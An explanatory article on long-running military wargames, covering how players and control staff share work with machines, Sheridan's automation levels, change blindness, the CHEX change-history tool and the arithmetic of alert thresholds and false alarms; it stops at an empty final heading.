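# Human-machine teaming and automated monitoring in long-running military wargames

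## What a long-running wargame is and how people and machines share its work

A wargame is a game in which people make decisions for opposing forces, and those decisions affect what happens next. Armed forces use wargames to test plans, teach officers and think through wars that have not happened. Many end within a few days, but a long-running wargame may last many days or weeks, let players join at different times over weeks, or belong to a series of games that share one continuing simulated world. No player or umpire can watch all of it, so the people who run these games leave some of the monitoring to machines, which log changes and raise alerts. Lately they have also given machines some of the planning and refereeing.

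Most accounts of how these games work come from the people who designed or ran them. These accounts are good evidence of how the games are run but weak evidence of what works best.

### Wargames, simulations and exercises

The US Joint Staff defines wargames in much the same way, as representations of conflict or competition in which people "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Phillip Pournelle, a wargame designer and former US Navy operations analyst, quotes that definition in *Does it Matter if You Call it a Wargame?* and complains that officials often call an unstructured group conversation a wargame. He reads the definition strictly, as requiring live competitors. Under that reading, a team that walks through its own plan is rehearsing, even if the exercise is useful, because no opponent is trying to wreck the plan.

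A computer simulation that runs without players is also not a wargame, because nobody decides anything after it starts. Loper and Sitterle (2023), in *Evolving LVC to Include Evaluation of Human-AI Teaming Dynamics*, describe how the military usually classifies simulations by who is in them. In a live simulation, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual one, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a flight simulator. In a constructive one, both are simulated. A constructive simulation can run unattended, repeating the same battle a thousand times to yield good statistics. Many wargames use one to work out which ship detected or sank which, but they are still wargames because the orders come from people who will see the results and have to give orders again.

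Field exercises are live simulations, and like wargames they can have a thinking opponent. *Massively Multi-Player (MMP) Environments for Asymmetric Warfare* (Mayo, Singer and Kusumoto, 2005) describes a skilled opposing force at the US Army's training centres that keeps changing its tactics. Unlike wargames, field exercises use real crews and vehicles, which are expensive and which nobody may destroy. LaVopa writes in *Building Warfighting Competence* that exercises at sea typically capture only limited aspects of a major war, under careful control. A wargame doesn't use the real hardware, so it can simulate as many ship losses as the players' mistakes would cause.

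### Three ways for a game to be long

The simplest long-running wargame is a single game that lasts many days. LaVopa spent almost two years in the Halsey programme at the US Naval War College, which runs three ten-week wargames a year. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a later game at the same college that was shorter but far more crowded, with over 700 participants and 20 hours of play a day for nine days. People in games like these take part from start to finish, and miss things only because they are asleep, off shift or looking at something else.

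Other games let players come and go. SIGNAL, a three-player online game about nuclear escalation, ran on a public website that people could use outside organised events. Its designers at Sandia National Laboratories made the rules strict enough that no umpire had to interpret a move (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021, *Experiences with SIGNAL*). SIGNAL is an imperfect example, though, because each match still needed three people online together. Despite an audience of thousands, many players complained of waiting several minutes without finding a match. Team members took turns at "play duty", logging in when an automated message alerted them that someone was looking for opponents. If a player lost the connection, the other two could wait or give the empty seat to a computer-controlled player.

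Perla and Markowitz (2009) describe a fuller version of the idea in *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, a study for the Naval War College. Junior players work through the tactical detail for long stretches, and a senior commander checks in at the end of an ordinary working day, hears a briefing and gives new guidance. This resembles a real air headquarters where, according to the study, planners work constantly on the order that assigns aircraft to missions, while the commander seldom hears more than one or two short briefings about it in a day.

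The last arrangement keeps the simulated world going between sessions. In the early 2000s the US Army adapted a commercial online game into a training system called the Asymmetric Warfare – Virtual Training Technology. Its modelled places included a square kilometre of terrain resembling Baghdad. A soldier who logged out and came back found the world as other users had left it. Organisers could reset a scenario or let it run indefinitely. The system was more a training environment than a wargame, and Mayo and colleagues describe exercises lasting months as something it made possible.

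*Stayin' Alive* (Dillman, Hazen and Chawla, 2014) distinguishes this kind of persistence from re-use. If the staff reload last month's scenario, a bridge that somebody blew up is standing again, but in a persistent world it stays down, and neither side can move supplies across it until somebody repairs it. Simulated civilians should also behave differently, for instance by avoiding a bombed market. Dillman and colleagues found little demand for persistence in two common military uses. Experimenters want the same conditions in every run, which lasting damage would spoil, and trainers want to repeat similar scenarios until trainees learn a skill. Dillman and colleagues also expected the staff cost of maintaining one storyline to be prohibitive, which probably explains why examples are scarce.

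### Moves, clocks and jumps

In move-step play, players write orders, then the game pauses, often overnight, while umpires work out the results before the next turn. In running-time play, the simulation and the umpires keep working without that pause. Compton and colleagues found that detailed computer models move a game from move-step towards running-time play. The models take a long time to run and need human decisions partway through, so the work no longer fits between turns.

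Perla and Markowitz argue that the two forms are essentially the same, because a move is one very long tick of a game clock. In both, the length of the game depends on how much real time it takes to play a given amount of simulated time. In their example, a game has to cover three strategic decisions, each taking about 30 days of war, and each day of war needs at least an hour of play. That comes to at least 90 hours, or more than eleven days at eight hours of play a day, not counting time spent arguing about results.

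Designers can shorten this in a few ways. They can run the clock fast in quiet periods and slow it when forces meet, though the change of pace confuses inexperienced players. They can also switch scale, as some hobby games do, moving fleets in steps of hours until they come into contact, then individual ships in steps of minutes. Or they can use a time jump to skip days or weeks.

Jumping a game forward in time is risky, as a story from Perla and Markowitz shows. A US Air Force general playing in a large computer-driven game ended the day by telling the controllers to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight the controllers jumped the game forward by several weeks, during which the enemy changed its line of advance towards the capital that the general's side was defending. The aircraft kept bombing the positions the enemy had left, because those were the last orders anyone had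 given. The controllers were people, but a program that stands in for an absent player can fail in the same way. Perla and Markowitz thought that a game that keeps running when players leave would need such programs as "artificial commanders".

### The staff

Players make the decisions that the game exists to study. Everyone who runs the game is control staff. Umpires adjudicate, meaning they decide the results of the players' orders, using judgement, rules, a computer model or a mixture of these. Model operators enter orders into the simulation and check its output. Analysts record what the players decided and why, and later work out what can be learned from the game. A game director is responsible for the whole game.

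These jobs need different knowledge, and few people have all of it. Compton and colleagues note that a technician may be able to run a model without being able to tell whether its output makes military sense, while an expert on a weapon may not know how to enter it into the model. Running-time play is also difficult because tactical decisions come up when the commanders are busy or absent. In Global 21, a few players on each side formed a "Battle Watch", which made those decisions within the limits of the orders already given. Analysts then had to distinguish the watch's decisions from the commanders'.

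Machine help looks attractive in long games largely because staff are scarce and can struggle to keep up. The Naval War College once used a hundred or more controllers and facilitators to manage its big annual games, but by 2009, according to Perla and Markowitz, it no longer had the uniformed staff to do so. The college also tried running a simulation at close to real time during the day and pushing the game forward several days each night, but the operators could not keep up.

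### When automation becomes teaming

Automation means that a machine does a job a person would otherwise do, such as sounding an alarm when a ship's fuel falls below a fifth. Human-machine teaming also requires that people and machines divide one task and that each acts on what the other does. A planning aid that drafts a route, takes an officer's objection and drafts another is teaming, at least in a small way. The machine may be ordinary software or an AI tool, meaning a language model or other learned system. Some US military writing of late 2026 calls these AI tools "super intelligence", or SI.

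Researchers disagree about what separates a machine teammate from a tool. For Loper and Sitterle, the designers' intention matters most: they must have built the system to work cooperatively with people towards something that neither could do alone. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, doubt that the usual definitions can separate teammates from tools at all. They discarded 111 of 252 papers from their review for using "human-AI teaming" to mean any system with people and AI in it, without describing the arrangement further. The 53 experimental papers they finally analysed fell into five distinct types of team. A result from one type may not apply to another, so it is worth checking who depended on whom in any experiment, and for what.

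A more practical question is which part of a job the machine has taken over. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered it in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which is still the standard scheme. They divided work into four stages:

1. Gathering information, such as collecting position reports from every ship.
2. Interpreting it, such as working out that three of those ships are converging on a port.
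3. Choosing what to do, such as deciding to send a submarine.
4. Acting, such as issuing the order.

A machine can do a little or a lot at each stage. For the stages of choosing and acting, the paper used a ten-point scale that Sheridan had helped to devise. At level 1 the machine gives no help. At level 2 it lists the options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 up it acts by itself. It always reports its actions to people at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when the program's own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 people are not involved at all.

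The scale fits the first two stages more loosely. In those stages, a low level might mean sorting reports by urgency, and a higher level might mean filtering out reports that seem unimportant.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is very large in a game that runs overnight. If the player is asleep, a level 5 system does nothing, while a level 6 system sends the submarine. Loper and Sitterle also warn that learned systems may behave differently later on if they keep learning. A setting that suited the first day of a game may therefore not suit the tenth.

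### Situation awareness

A player who leaves gathering and interpreting information to a machine still has to understand the war. This understanding is usually called situation awareness. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* illustrates with pilots and plant operators. The first is perception, such as a pilot reading the altitude and heading. The second is comprehension, which means combining such readings to understand what is going on. The third is projection, which means predicting what will happen if nobody intervenes.

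Each level depends on the one below. A Blue commander may see two Red tankers leave harbour (perception), realise that they are there to refuel warships (comprehension) and expect a Red squadron to appear much further south by Thursday (projection). If the commander never notices the tankers, comprehension and projection do not follow. People can miss visible changes when their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call change blindness. Software can also put every tanker on the screen without helping the commander predict the squadron's movement.

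### Two hard cases

In a command-post exercise, a headquarters staff works at its usual desks while a simulation generates the battle. Perla and Markowitz place such exercises on the "fuzzy grey boundary" between wargames and exercises, and Pournelle counts them as rehearsals. The Joint Staff's wording is broad enough to include one even if a computer runs the enemy, since the staff still make decisions and face the consequences. Under the definition used here, the event is a wargame if a person commands the enemy and is free to exploit the staff's mistakes, whatever its organisers call it. If the enemy follows a script or a program, the event is an exercise, even if it uses the same room and software. Exercises still give useful evidence about how staffs watch their screens, although a scripted enemy may surprise them less often.

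A map that updates itself but never offers advice is highly automated in gathering information and not automated in choosing or acting. It does a little interpreting if it merges two reports into a single ship. It is not a teammate, because the player's decisions about the war don't change how it works. It isn't neutral, though, because someone set the rules for which contacts it draws and how long old ones stay on the screen. A player who assumes a blank patch of sea is empty, despite a scout's report to the contrary, is showing automation bias, which means giving a machine's advice or silence more weight than the other evidence supports.

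### One day of an invented game

Suppose Blue and Red are fighting over a strait in a ten-day game. The commanders play from 08:00 to 20:00, but the simulation runs all night in real time, with one watch officer on duty for each side.

| Time | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | Collect position and fuel reports; update the map | Commanders choose the day's plans; their staffs write the orders |
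| 12:00–20:00 | Calculate detections and losses; log each order with its time | Umpires accept or overrule the results; model operators correct inputs; analysts ask commanders for their reasons |
| 20:00–07:00 | Keep ships on their last orders; alert the watch when a contact crosses a set line | Watch officers make tactical decisions within those orders; a night umpire and a model operator stay on duty |
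| 07:00–08:00 | List the changes since 20:00 | Watch officers brief the commanders; analysts mark which decisions the watch made |

At 08:00 Blue's commander knows what the software listed and what the watch officer thought worth mentioning, and plans the second day from that.

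## Noticing what has changed: change blindness and change-history tools

Blue's commander needs a list of the night's changes because a tactical map shows only the current situation. Without the list, the commander would have to remember last night's map and compare it with this morning's. People do this badly even after a break of a few seconds, and they tend to think they are good at it.

Researchers have built tools that identify what has changed, and have tested them mainly in simulated naval air defence. The evidence below comes from laboratory experiments, mostly with students in sessions of an hour or two. No interruption lasted longer than two minutes, and none of the experiments was a wargame.

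### Why people miss changes

People usually notice a change because something flickers or jumps. If a blink, a flash or a newly opened window hides the flicker or jump, they can find the change only by comparing the scene with their memory of it, which is rarely detailed enough. The resulting failure to notice is called change blindness. St. John and Smallman (2006) describe the usual demonstration in *Getting Back Up to Speed*. An experimenter shows two pictures that differ in one prominent element, with a short blank screen between them, and viewers need considerable time and effort to find the difference.

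Changes are harder to spot on a tactical map than in a photograph because everything on the map moves. Suppose a player looks away for two minutes while a dozen identical yellow symbols cross the screen. The one that was near the coast could now be any of four, and until the player works out which, they can't tell whether it turned or sped up. People can guess from position and appearance after a short gap, but St. John and Smallman think matching symbols to their earlier positions may be nearly impossible after a long gap.

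People can miss changes even on a display with few objects. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) asked participants to identify which of eight objects of interest on a naval combat display had changed. Participants needed two or more selections on nearly a third of the trials. On 15% of the trials, they made three wrong selections and then did no better than random guessing.

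*Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays* (Durlach and Chen, 2003) tested how well people notice changes to a single object. Eighteen students watched a command display that the US Army already had in the field. It showed a fixed symbol for the viewer's own position and at most one other symbol. The students caught every appearance and disappearance, but they missed about a quarter of the changes in vehicle type. When a Bradley (an armoured infantry carrier) turned into a wheeled vehicle or the reverse, they noticed only 53% of the time, probably because the two small symbols look alike. They also missed more than a quarter of the short moves near the edge of the map. Durlach and Chen point out that an enemy unit on a real display is likely to move this way.

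The students had small jobs to do on the same screen, such as sending a message, and these opened windows over the map. When the symbol changed during one of these jobs, or just as the last window closed, detection fell to about half. That figure comes from 11 changes, each shown to only eight or nine students. The situation is common, though, since players open and close windows all day.

People are also more likely to miss a change when others happen at the same time. *Detection Of Icon Appearance And Disappearance On A Digital Situation Awareness Display* (Durlach, Kring and Bowens, 2008) reports an experiment with a similar Army map. Participants detected a change 79.6% of the time when it happened alone and 69.3% of the time when two others happened with it. They detected all three only 37% of the time. A commander who comes back after a night away has many more than three changes to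 detect.

### How a change-history table works

The best-studied remedy is a tool called Change History EXplicit, or CHEX, which Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John developed at Pacific Science & Engineering, a company in San Diego. It works in five steps:

1. The designers decide which changes matter, after studying the task and interviewing users. One rule might be that an unknown aircraft has dropped below 10,000 feet.
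2. Small programs, which Smallman and St. John call "sentinels", check the incoming data against these rules all the time.
3. When a rule applies, the software adds a row to a table beside the map. The row gives the time, the aircraft's identification number and a few words on what changed.
4. The user sorts the table by time, by aircraft or by type of change, depending on the job.
5. When the user selects a row, the software circles that aircraft on the map, opens its data and highlights every other row about it. Selecting the aircraft on the map highlights its rows in the table.

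The fifth step distinguishes CHEX from an ordinary log. A plain list gives an identification number, which the user must then find on the map. Marking every change on the map removes the need to search but soon clutters the map. CHEX keeps the descriptions beside the map and shows where one belongs when the user asks.

The first step is the weak point in practice, because somebody has to choose rules that catch the important changes without raising too many false alarms. This problem mostly did not arise in the experiments, since the simulation tracked exactly what had changed, so the table was always right.

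### Alerts, replays and tables compared

Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes their 2003 experiment on CHEX. Undergraduates watched either 13 or 40 aircraft and had to identify the most threatening changes, both while watching and after a minute of mental arithmetic. Some had only the map. Others also had a plain list of changes in time order, the same list with a red circle around each changed aircraft, or CHEX.

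Students with only the map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes, and their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task. The plain list helped, but adding the circles did not improve results further, perhaps because the circles all look the same and fill up a busy map. On the crowded map, CHEX improved identification speed by 80% over the bare map and by 40% over the circles.

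Many people first think of letting the returning user watch a recording of what happened. St. John, Smallman and Manes tested this in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005) with 35 people, each using one of five displays. Participants watched about 50 aircraft in three 15-minute scenarios, which averaged 36 significant changes each. The screen went blank five times per scenario, three times for 30 seconds and twice for two minutes, while the aircraft kept flying. The results below combine figures from this paper and from Smallman and St. John's account of the study.

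| Display | What the user had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | The current situation | Found about 60% of changes |
| Plain replay | The missed period at 20 times normal speed | Found about 60%, with the slowest responses |
| Marked replay | The same, with a red triangle on each changed aircraft during the replay | Found nearly 80% |
| Markers without replay | A red triangle that stayed until the user reported the change | Few misses, but the most wrong descriptions |
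| CHEX | The linked table, with a "pop" sound for each new row | Found all changes, with the fewest wrong descriptions |

Plain replay did badly because users still had to notice each change themselves, now at 20 times the speed, and because it kept them away from the live map for longer. After an interruption, they took an average of 32 seconds to report a change, compared with 23 seconds for people with only the map and 10 seconds for people with CHEX. Replay users still pressed the button more than 30 times a scenario. With markers, users knew which aircraft had changed but had to guess how.

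CHEX's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the table listed exactly the changes that participants had to report, so the task was close to copying a list. The tool's inventors also ran the test and recruited some participants from their own company. It is still useful to know that people can work quickly from such a table after a break, which they could not do from a replay. But real operators usually have other work to do besides reporting changes.

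### The same tool in a busier job

Psychologists at Université Laval in Quebec added the table to a simulation of air defence on a Canadian frigate. Participants classified each aircraft as hostile, uncertain or non-hostile by checking five readings, such as its altitude and country of origin. They judged how soon the hostile ones would reach the ship and fired missiles at them, one at a time. Meanwhile, an aircraft they had already classified as non-hostile could turn hostile. Participants had to notice the change and act on it, but they were not asked to report it.

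Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2012) found in *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations* that CHEX did not help people notice these changes. The tool made them worse at the rest of the job, and they rated the work as mentally harder. A version that gave them less information was no more effective.

Eye tracking gave some idea of why. In the first of two experiments in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) gave CHEX to 25 students and had 26 others do the same work without it. Each student played 16 four-minute scenarios. Each scenario had 33 changes, eight of which were an aircraft turning hostile. The researchers counted one of these eight as missed if the student did nothing to the aircraft within 15 seconds.

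Students with CHEX missed 14.9% of the critical changes, and students without it missed 13.2%, a difference well within what chance would produce. The two groups were about equally fast and classified aircraft about equally well. But more hostile aircraft hit the ship in the CHEX group, and those students rated their mental load at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3 in the other group.

Eye tracking showed that people can miss a change either by never looking at it or by looking straight at it without taking it in. CHEX made no reliable difference to the first kind of miss and increased the second. Its users looked longer at the changes they went on to miss, about 1.1 seconds compared with 0.7, and they spent roughly half of that time on the table. They hardly used the table otherwise, and it took up 2.4% of their viewing time.

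In the second experiment, 39 new students only had to press a button whenever an aircraft turned hostile. This time, students who had CHEX missed far fewer changes, reacted faster and rated the work as easier (6.0 compared with 7.2). They looked at the table for 11.5% of the time and made nearly half their selections through it.

The Laval group also tested recovery from an interruption in *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015). Sixty-two students did the air-defence job with a change-history table, with a timeline showing when each aircraft would arrive, or with neither. In half the scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds while the students answered questions about the mission. After the interruption, students with no tool took an average of 2.1 seconds to make their first click, compared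 with 2.6 seconds for those with the change table and 3.0 seconds for those with the timeline. The change table also raised ratings of mental load and time pressure.

Half a second hardly matters in a wargame. The students with tools also seemed slower to return to their normal pace of decisions, and those with the change table seemed to defend the ship less well, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance. More importantly, the researchers let no aircraft turn hostile during the blank period or for 20 seconds on either side of it, so that they could measure the interruption alone. The students therefore had the drawbacks of a table on the screen when it had no new threat to show them.

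### Why the table stopped helping

The 2016 results don't support the simplest explanation, that the table drew people's eyes away from the map at the wrong moment. Students barely looked at the table, and they were not reliably more likely to miss a change because they were looking elsewhere.

Vallières and colleagues think the students had no attention to spare. Even deciding whether to check the table takes effort, and a person already working at capacity may then look at a change without noticing it. The higher ratings of mental load fit this explanation, as does the second experiment, in which the same table helped people who had only one job.

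However, that experiment also had the computer do the classifying, so a student who followed up a row could read the aircraft's threat level in one place instead of checking five readings, as in the first experiment. The table may have failed there partly because each row led to more work than the student had time for, and the two experiments can't separate this effect from that of the number of jobs.

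Clutter probably contributed, since the Laval table listed every change, while St. John and colleagues listed only significant ones. A better filter might help but is unlikely to solve the problem completely, because the cluttered table worked well in the single-job experiment and the lighter version failed in 2012.

The two groups also gave people different amounts of time to report a change, a difference that gets less attention. St. John and colleagues allowed up to three minutes, while the Laval group allowed 15 seconds, and some aircraft were less than 15 seconds from hitting the ship. A log gives people a second chance to notice a change, which helps little if the ship has already been hit. None of these experiments varied the time available, so its effect on a log's usefulness is still a guess, but I expect it to matter a great deal in a game where ships take hours to cross a strait.

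Lack of practice is a weaker explanation. Students in the busy job used the table about as much at the end of the session as at the beginning. However, the session lasted only two hours, and a player who had the table for ten days might learn to use it better.

The measure of noticed changes was also flawed. In the busy job, a student who clicked on a newly hostile aircraft for some other reason got credit for noticing the change. Vallières and colleagues suspect that this is why students without the table appeared to miss fewer changes in the busy job than in the easy one. The error could have hidden a real difference between the groups in either direction. The extra hits on the ship are better evidence that the table did harm, because they don't depend on this way of counting.

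The two research groups differ on what to show someone who has just come back. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest hiding the tool at first and bringing it back gradually, because workload is highest just after an interruption. St. John and Smallman suggest the reverse. In another of their experiments, people supervised a mission and received messages about it. Those returning from a break did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until requested.

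Both could be right, depending on whether the returning person has to act at once. A commander who has time to read before giving orders is doing something close to the single job in which CHEX worked. A watch officer who looks up from a phone call mid-battle is in a situation closer to the frigate simulation, and may do better with a clear map and a colleague to read the table.

### A player returns after twelve hours

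Suppose Blue's commander leaves at 20:00 and returns at 08:00. Blue's destroyers are due to enter the strait at 10:00. A replay at 20 times normal speed would take 36 minutes, and the commander would probably miss much of what it showed. A complete log might run to hundreds of rows, most of them about routine turns.

A change belongs in the log if it could alter an order. Such changes include enemy movements, actions Blue's own watch officer took overnight, and rulings the umpires revised. The log must draw only on information Blue could have, because a log built from the simulation's true state would reveal the position of every hidden Red submarine.

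The next choice is the order of the rows. Time order is good for reconstructing a sequence of events, but here it would put a patrol aircraft that has already gone home at the top. It makes more sense to rank changes by how soon they affect a decision, and then by how hard it would be to recover from ignoring them:

| Rank | Time | Change | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:30 | Watch officer moved Blue's submarine north | It was supposed to protect the destroyers at 10:00 |
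| 2 | 04:00 | Blue lost contact with a Red submarine | It could reach the destroyers' route by 10:00 |
| 3 | 03:10 | Umpires reversed a ruling, so a Blue frigate is still afloat | It could escort the destroyers instead |
| 4 | 22:40 | Two Red tankers left harbour | Red warships may move south in a few days |
| 5 | 21:15 | A Red patrol aircraft crossed the strait and returned | It needs no decision now |

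The software can produce this ranking only if it has a record of the 10:00 plan. St. John and Smallman divide recovery into four stages: preparing for the interruption, remembering what one was doing, finding the changes, and working out what they mean. CHEX helps mainly with finding the changes. A note the commander writes at 20:00, such as "submarine must be in the strait by 10:00", would help the commander remember the plan and give the software the record it needs for the ranking. The ranking will sometimes be wrong, so the commander should be able to switch back to time order and see every row.

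Even a well-ranked list leaves a lot out. The top two rows are one event, in which the watch officer sent the submarine after the Red one and then lost it. The table doesn't include this explanation unless the officer typed it in. It also omits things that failed to happen. If a supply ship was due at 05:00 and never arrived, nothing changed on the map, so no rule applied. The designers would have to enter expected events as well, with a rule for when they are late.

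The software can also miss slow changes. If Red's patrol boats move towards the strait at two miles an hour, each hour's movement may be too small to appear as a row, yet by morning the boats are 24 miles closer. The software can catch this by comparing the 20:00 map directly with the 08:00 map, as well as logging events as they occur.

A language model could turn the rows into a short briefing that is easier to read than the table, and could join the two submarine rows into one sentence about a failed chase. That sentence might be wrong if the model had inferred the chase from the timing and the officer had moved the submarine for some other reason. An omission would be even harder to spot, because a reader can't see a row that the briefing left out. One safeguard would be to link each sentence to its source rows, as CHEX links each row to the map.

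The experiments described here tested tables, markers, timelines and replays but not written summaries, so they can't show whether a player would catch a mistake in a summary. A useful trial would plant known errors and omissions in the morning briefing, give some commanders time to read it, and require others to start issuing orders immediately.

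## Alerts: thresholds, false alarms and missed events

An alert interrupts the commander to signal that something needs attention now, while a morning briefing can wait until there is time to read it. "Red destroyer turned south at 02:10" is a log entry. "Red destroyer will have your tanker in missile range within 20 minutes" is an alert. "Move the tanker north" is a recommendation, which depends on Blue's goals as well as the ships' positions. Unimportant changes can go in the log, but an alert about one is a mistake even if it is accurate.

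Tim Barrick, the director of wargaming at Marine Corps University, has suggested that software could tell players that they are within the threat range of three different weapon systems (Heckmann, *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking*). He proposed this as a remedy for "cognitive overload" in staffs that have to follow land, air, sea, space and cyber operations at once. Players could find out that they are in range by measuring distances on the map, if they thought to. After an alert, they would still decide whether to withdraw, attack or stay. Like the change log, the alert should use only what the player's own side has found.

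The experiments below were laboratory sessions of about three hours or less, mostly with students, and none was a wargame. The figures from security centres and hospitals describe real monitoring jobs but come from surveys and reviews.

### Hits, misses and thresholds

Suppose the software examines every event in the game, such as a ship turning or a radar switching on, and raises an alert for each one it judges important. If the event really is important, an alert is a hit and no alert is a miss. If it isn't, an alert is a false alarm and no alert is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the proportion of important events that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of unimportant events that do.

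Signal detection theory explains these rates by two properties of the software. Sensitivity is how well it can tell important events from unimportant ones. The threshold is how much evidence it needs before it raises an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real events at the price of more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Improving both rates at once takes better data or better rules. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, gives the usual measure of sensitivity:

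d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the software does no better than chance, and higher values are better.

### Why most alerts can be false

A player who hears an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true. Neither rate gives the answer, which also depends on how many important events there are:

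share of alerts that are true = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose a ten-day game produces 10,000 events, of which 20 matter. The table compares two settings.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Important events caught | 19 | 16 |
| Important events missed | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms, from 9,980 unimportant events | About 200 | About 10 |
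| Share of alerts that are true | About 9% | About 62% |

The two settings have almost the same sensitivity, with d′ at about 3.7 and 3.9, so they differ almost entirely in threshold. About 91% of the loose setting's alerts are false, even though it flags only 2% of unimportant events, because there are so many of those events.

The share of alerts that are true can also change while the settings stay the same. If the war goes quiet and only two events in 10,000 matter, about 1% of the loose setting's alerts are true. Players may then learn to ignore those alerts just before the fighting starts again.

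Computer security has long had this problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising it two decades ago and describes it as still a main cause of alert fatigue. The survey measures alert fatigue by how many alerts nobody investigates, how many harmless events people mistake for attacks, and how far their accuracy falls during a shift. A wargame's control staff could get the first figure directly from the software's records.

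Real workplaces have many more alerts than the invented game. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. Vectra AI has a commercial interest in high numbers, but research cited in the same paper gives similar ones for hospitals, where between 85% and 99.4% of clinical alarms are invalid and intensive-care nurses can face 350 alarms per bed per day.

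### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people depend on an alarm, which are compliance, or acting on an alert, and reliance, or assuming nothing is wrong when the alarm is silent and getting on with other work. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance. A player whose alarm often misses events has good reason to keep checking the map, but should still react at once when it sounds.

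Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its safe range and the student had to press a button. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

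As Meyer's distinction predicts, students with the miss-prone alarm reacted to a true alert about as fast as students with the perfect alarm (0.37 and 0.41 seconds), but they neglected the joystick task to watch the gauge. False alarms did more damage, slowing the reaction to a true alert to 1.69 seconds even though more than half of that group's alerts were true. They also hurt the joystick task while the alarm was silent, even though those students had no reason to look at the gauge then, since their alarm never missed a failure.

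Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and may come to think of the whole system as unreliable. However, the false-alarm group heard 72 alerts and the miss group only eight, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the alerts being false and how much from the more frequent interruptions.

Later results conflict on whether false alarms reduce reliance. In an experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, people under high risk re-checked more often after both alarms and silence when their system was prone to false alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, saw no obvious sign of false alarms reducing reliance, though they had not designed their four experiments to look for it.

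Those experiments are more useful for understanding how people respond when most alerts are false. In them, 256 students played chemical plant operators. They did arithmetic to order supplies while deciding whether to rework containers that an alarm had flagged. The researchers kept the alarm's hit and false-alarm rates constant but varied the number of faulty containers, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true.

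In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. When 10% of alarms were true, they responded to about 16% of them by the second block of trials. When 70% or more were true, they responded to nearly all of them. In the second experiment, they could inspect a container in about eight seconds, and they checked almost every alarm, even in the group where nine out of ten were false. The checks took time, so students in the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true completed about 61 supply orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to 14 seconds barely discouraged them. Adding a third task discouraged them more, and the group with 10% true alarms went back to ignoring most alarms.

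Wargame players can usually check an alert against the map, so the later experiments match their situation more closely. These experiments suggest that a watch officer will check even an unreliable alarm on a quiet night, but will stop checking it during a battle.

Ignoring an alarm can be sensible if checking is impossible and missing a real event does as much harm as responding needlessly, but in a war the two are rarely equal. At the loose setting, 9% of alerts are true, so acting without a check is the better choice if a miss is more than about ten times as harmful as a needless response. Losing a destroyer is easily that much worse than making a short, unnecessary change of course, but it may not be that much worse than needlessly abandoning the day's attack.

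False alarms are not always the worse error in experiments. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that a setting with four false alarms for each miss helped. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a study in which misses and false alarms damaged trust about equally when both were easy to spot. Misses may therefore seem less harmful partly because people overlook them.

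Some "false" alarms are also correct by the software's own rules. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) separates random alarms, which the driver can't explain, from unnecessary ones, where the algorithm detects a hazard that the driver doesn't consider dangerous. The two types affected trust and compliance differently. Barrick's alert would be unnecessary if the player already knew that all three weapons were out of ammunition. Control staff who record only "true" and "false" would lose this distinction. The remedies also differ, since fixing an unnecessary alert like this one means giving the software ammunition data rather than a stricter threshold.

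### How accurate an alarm has to be

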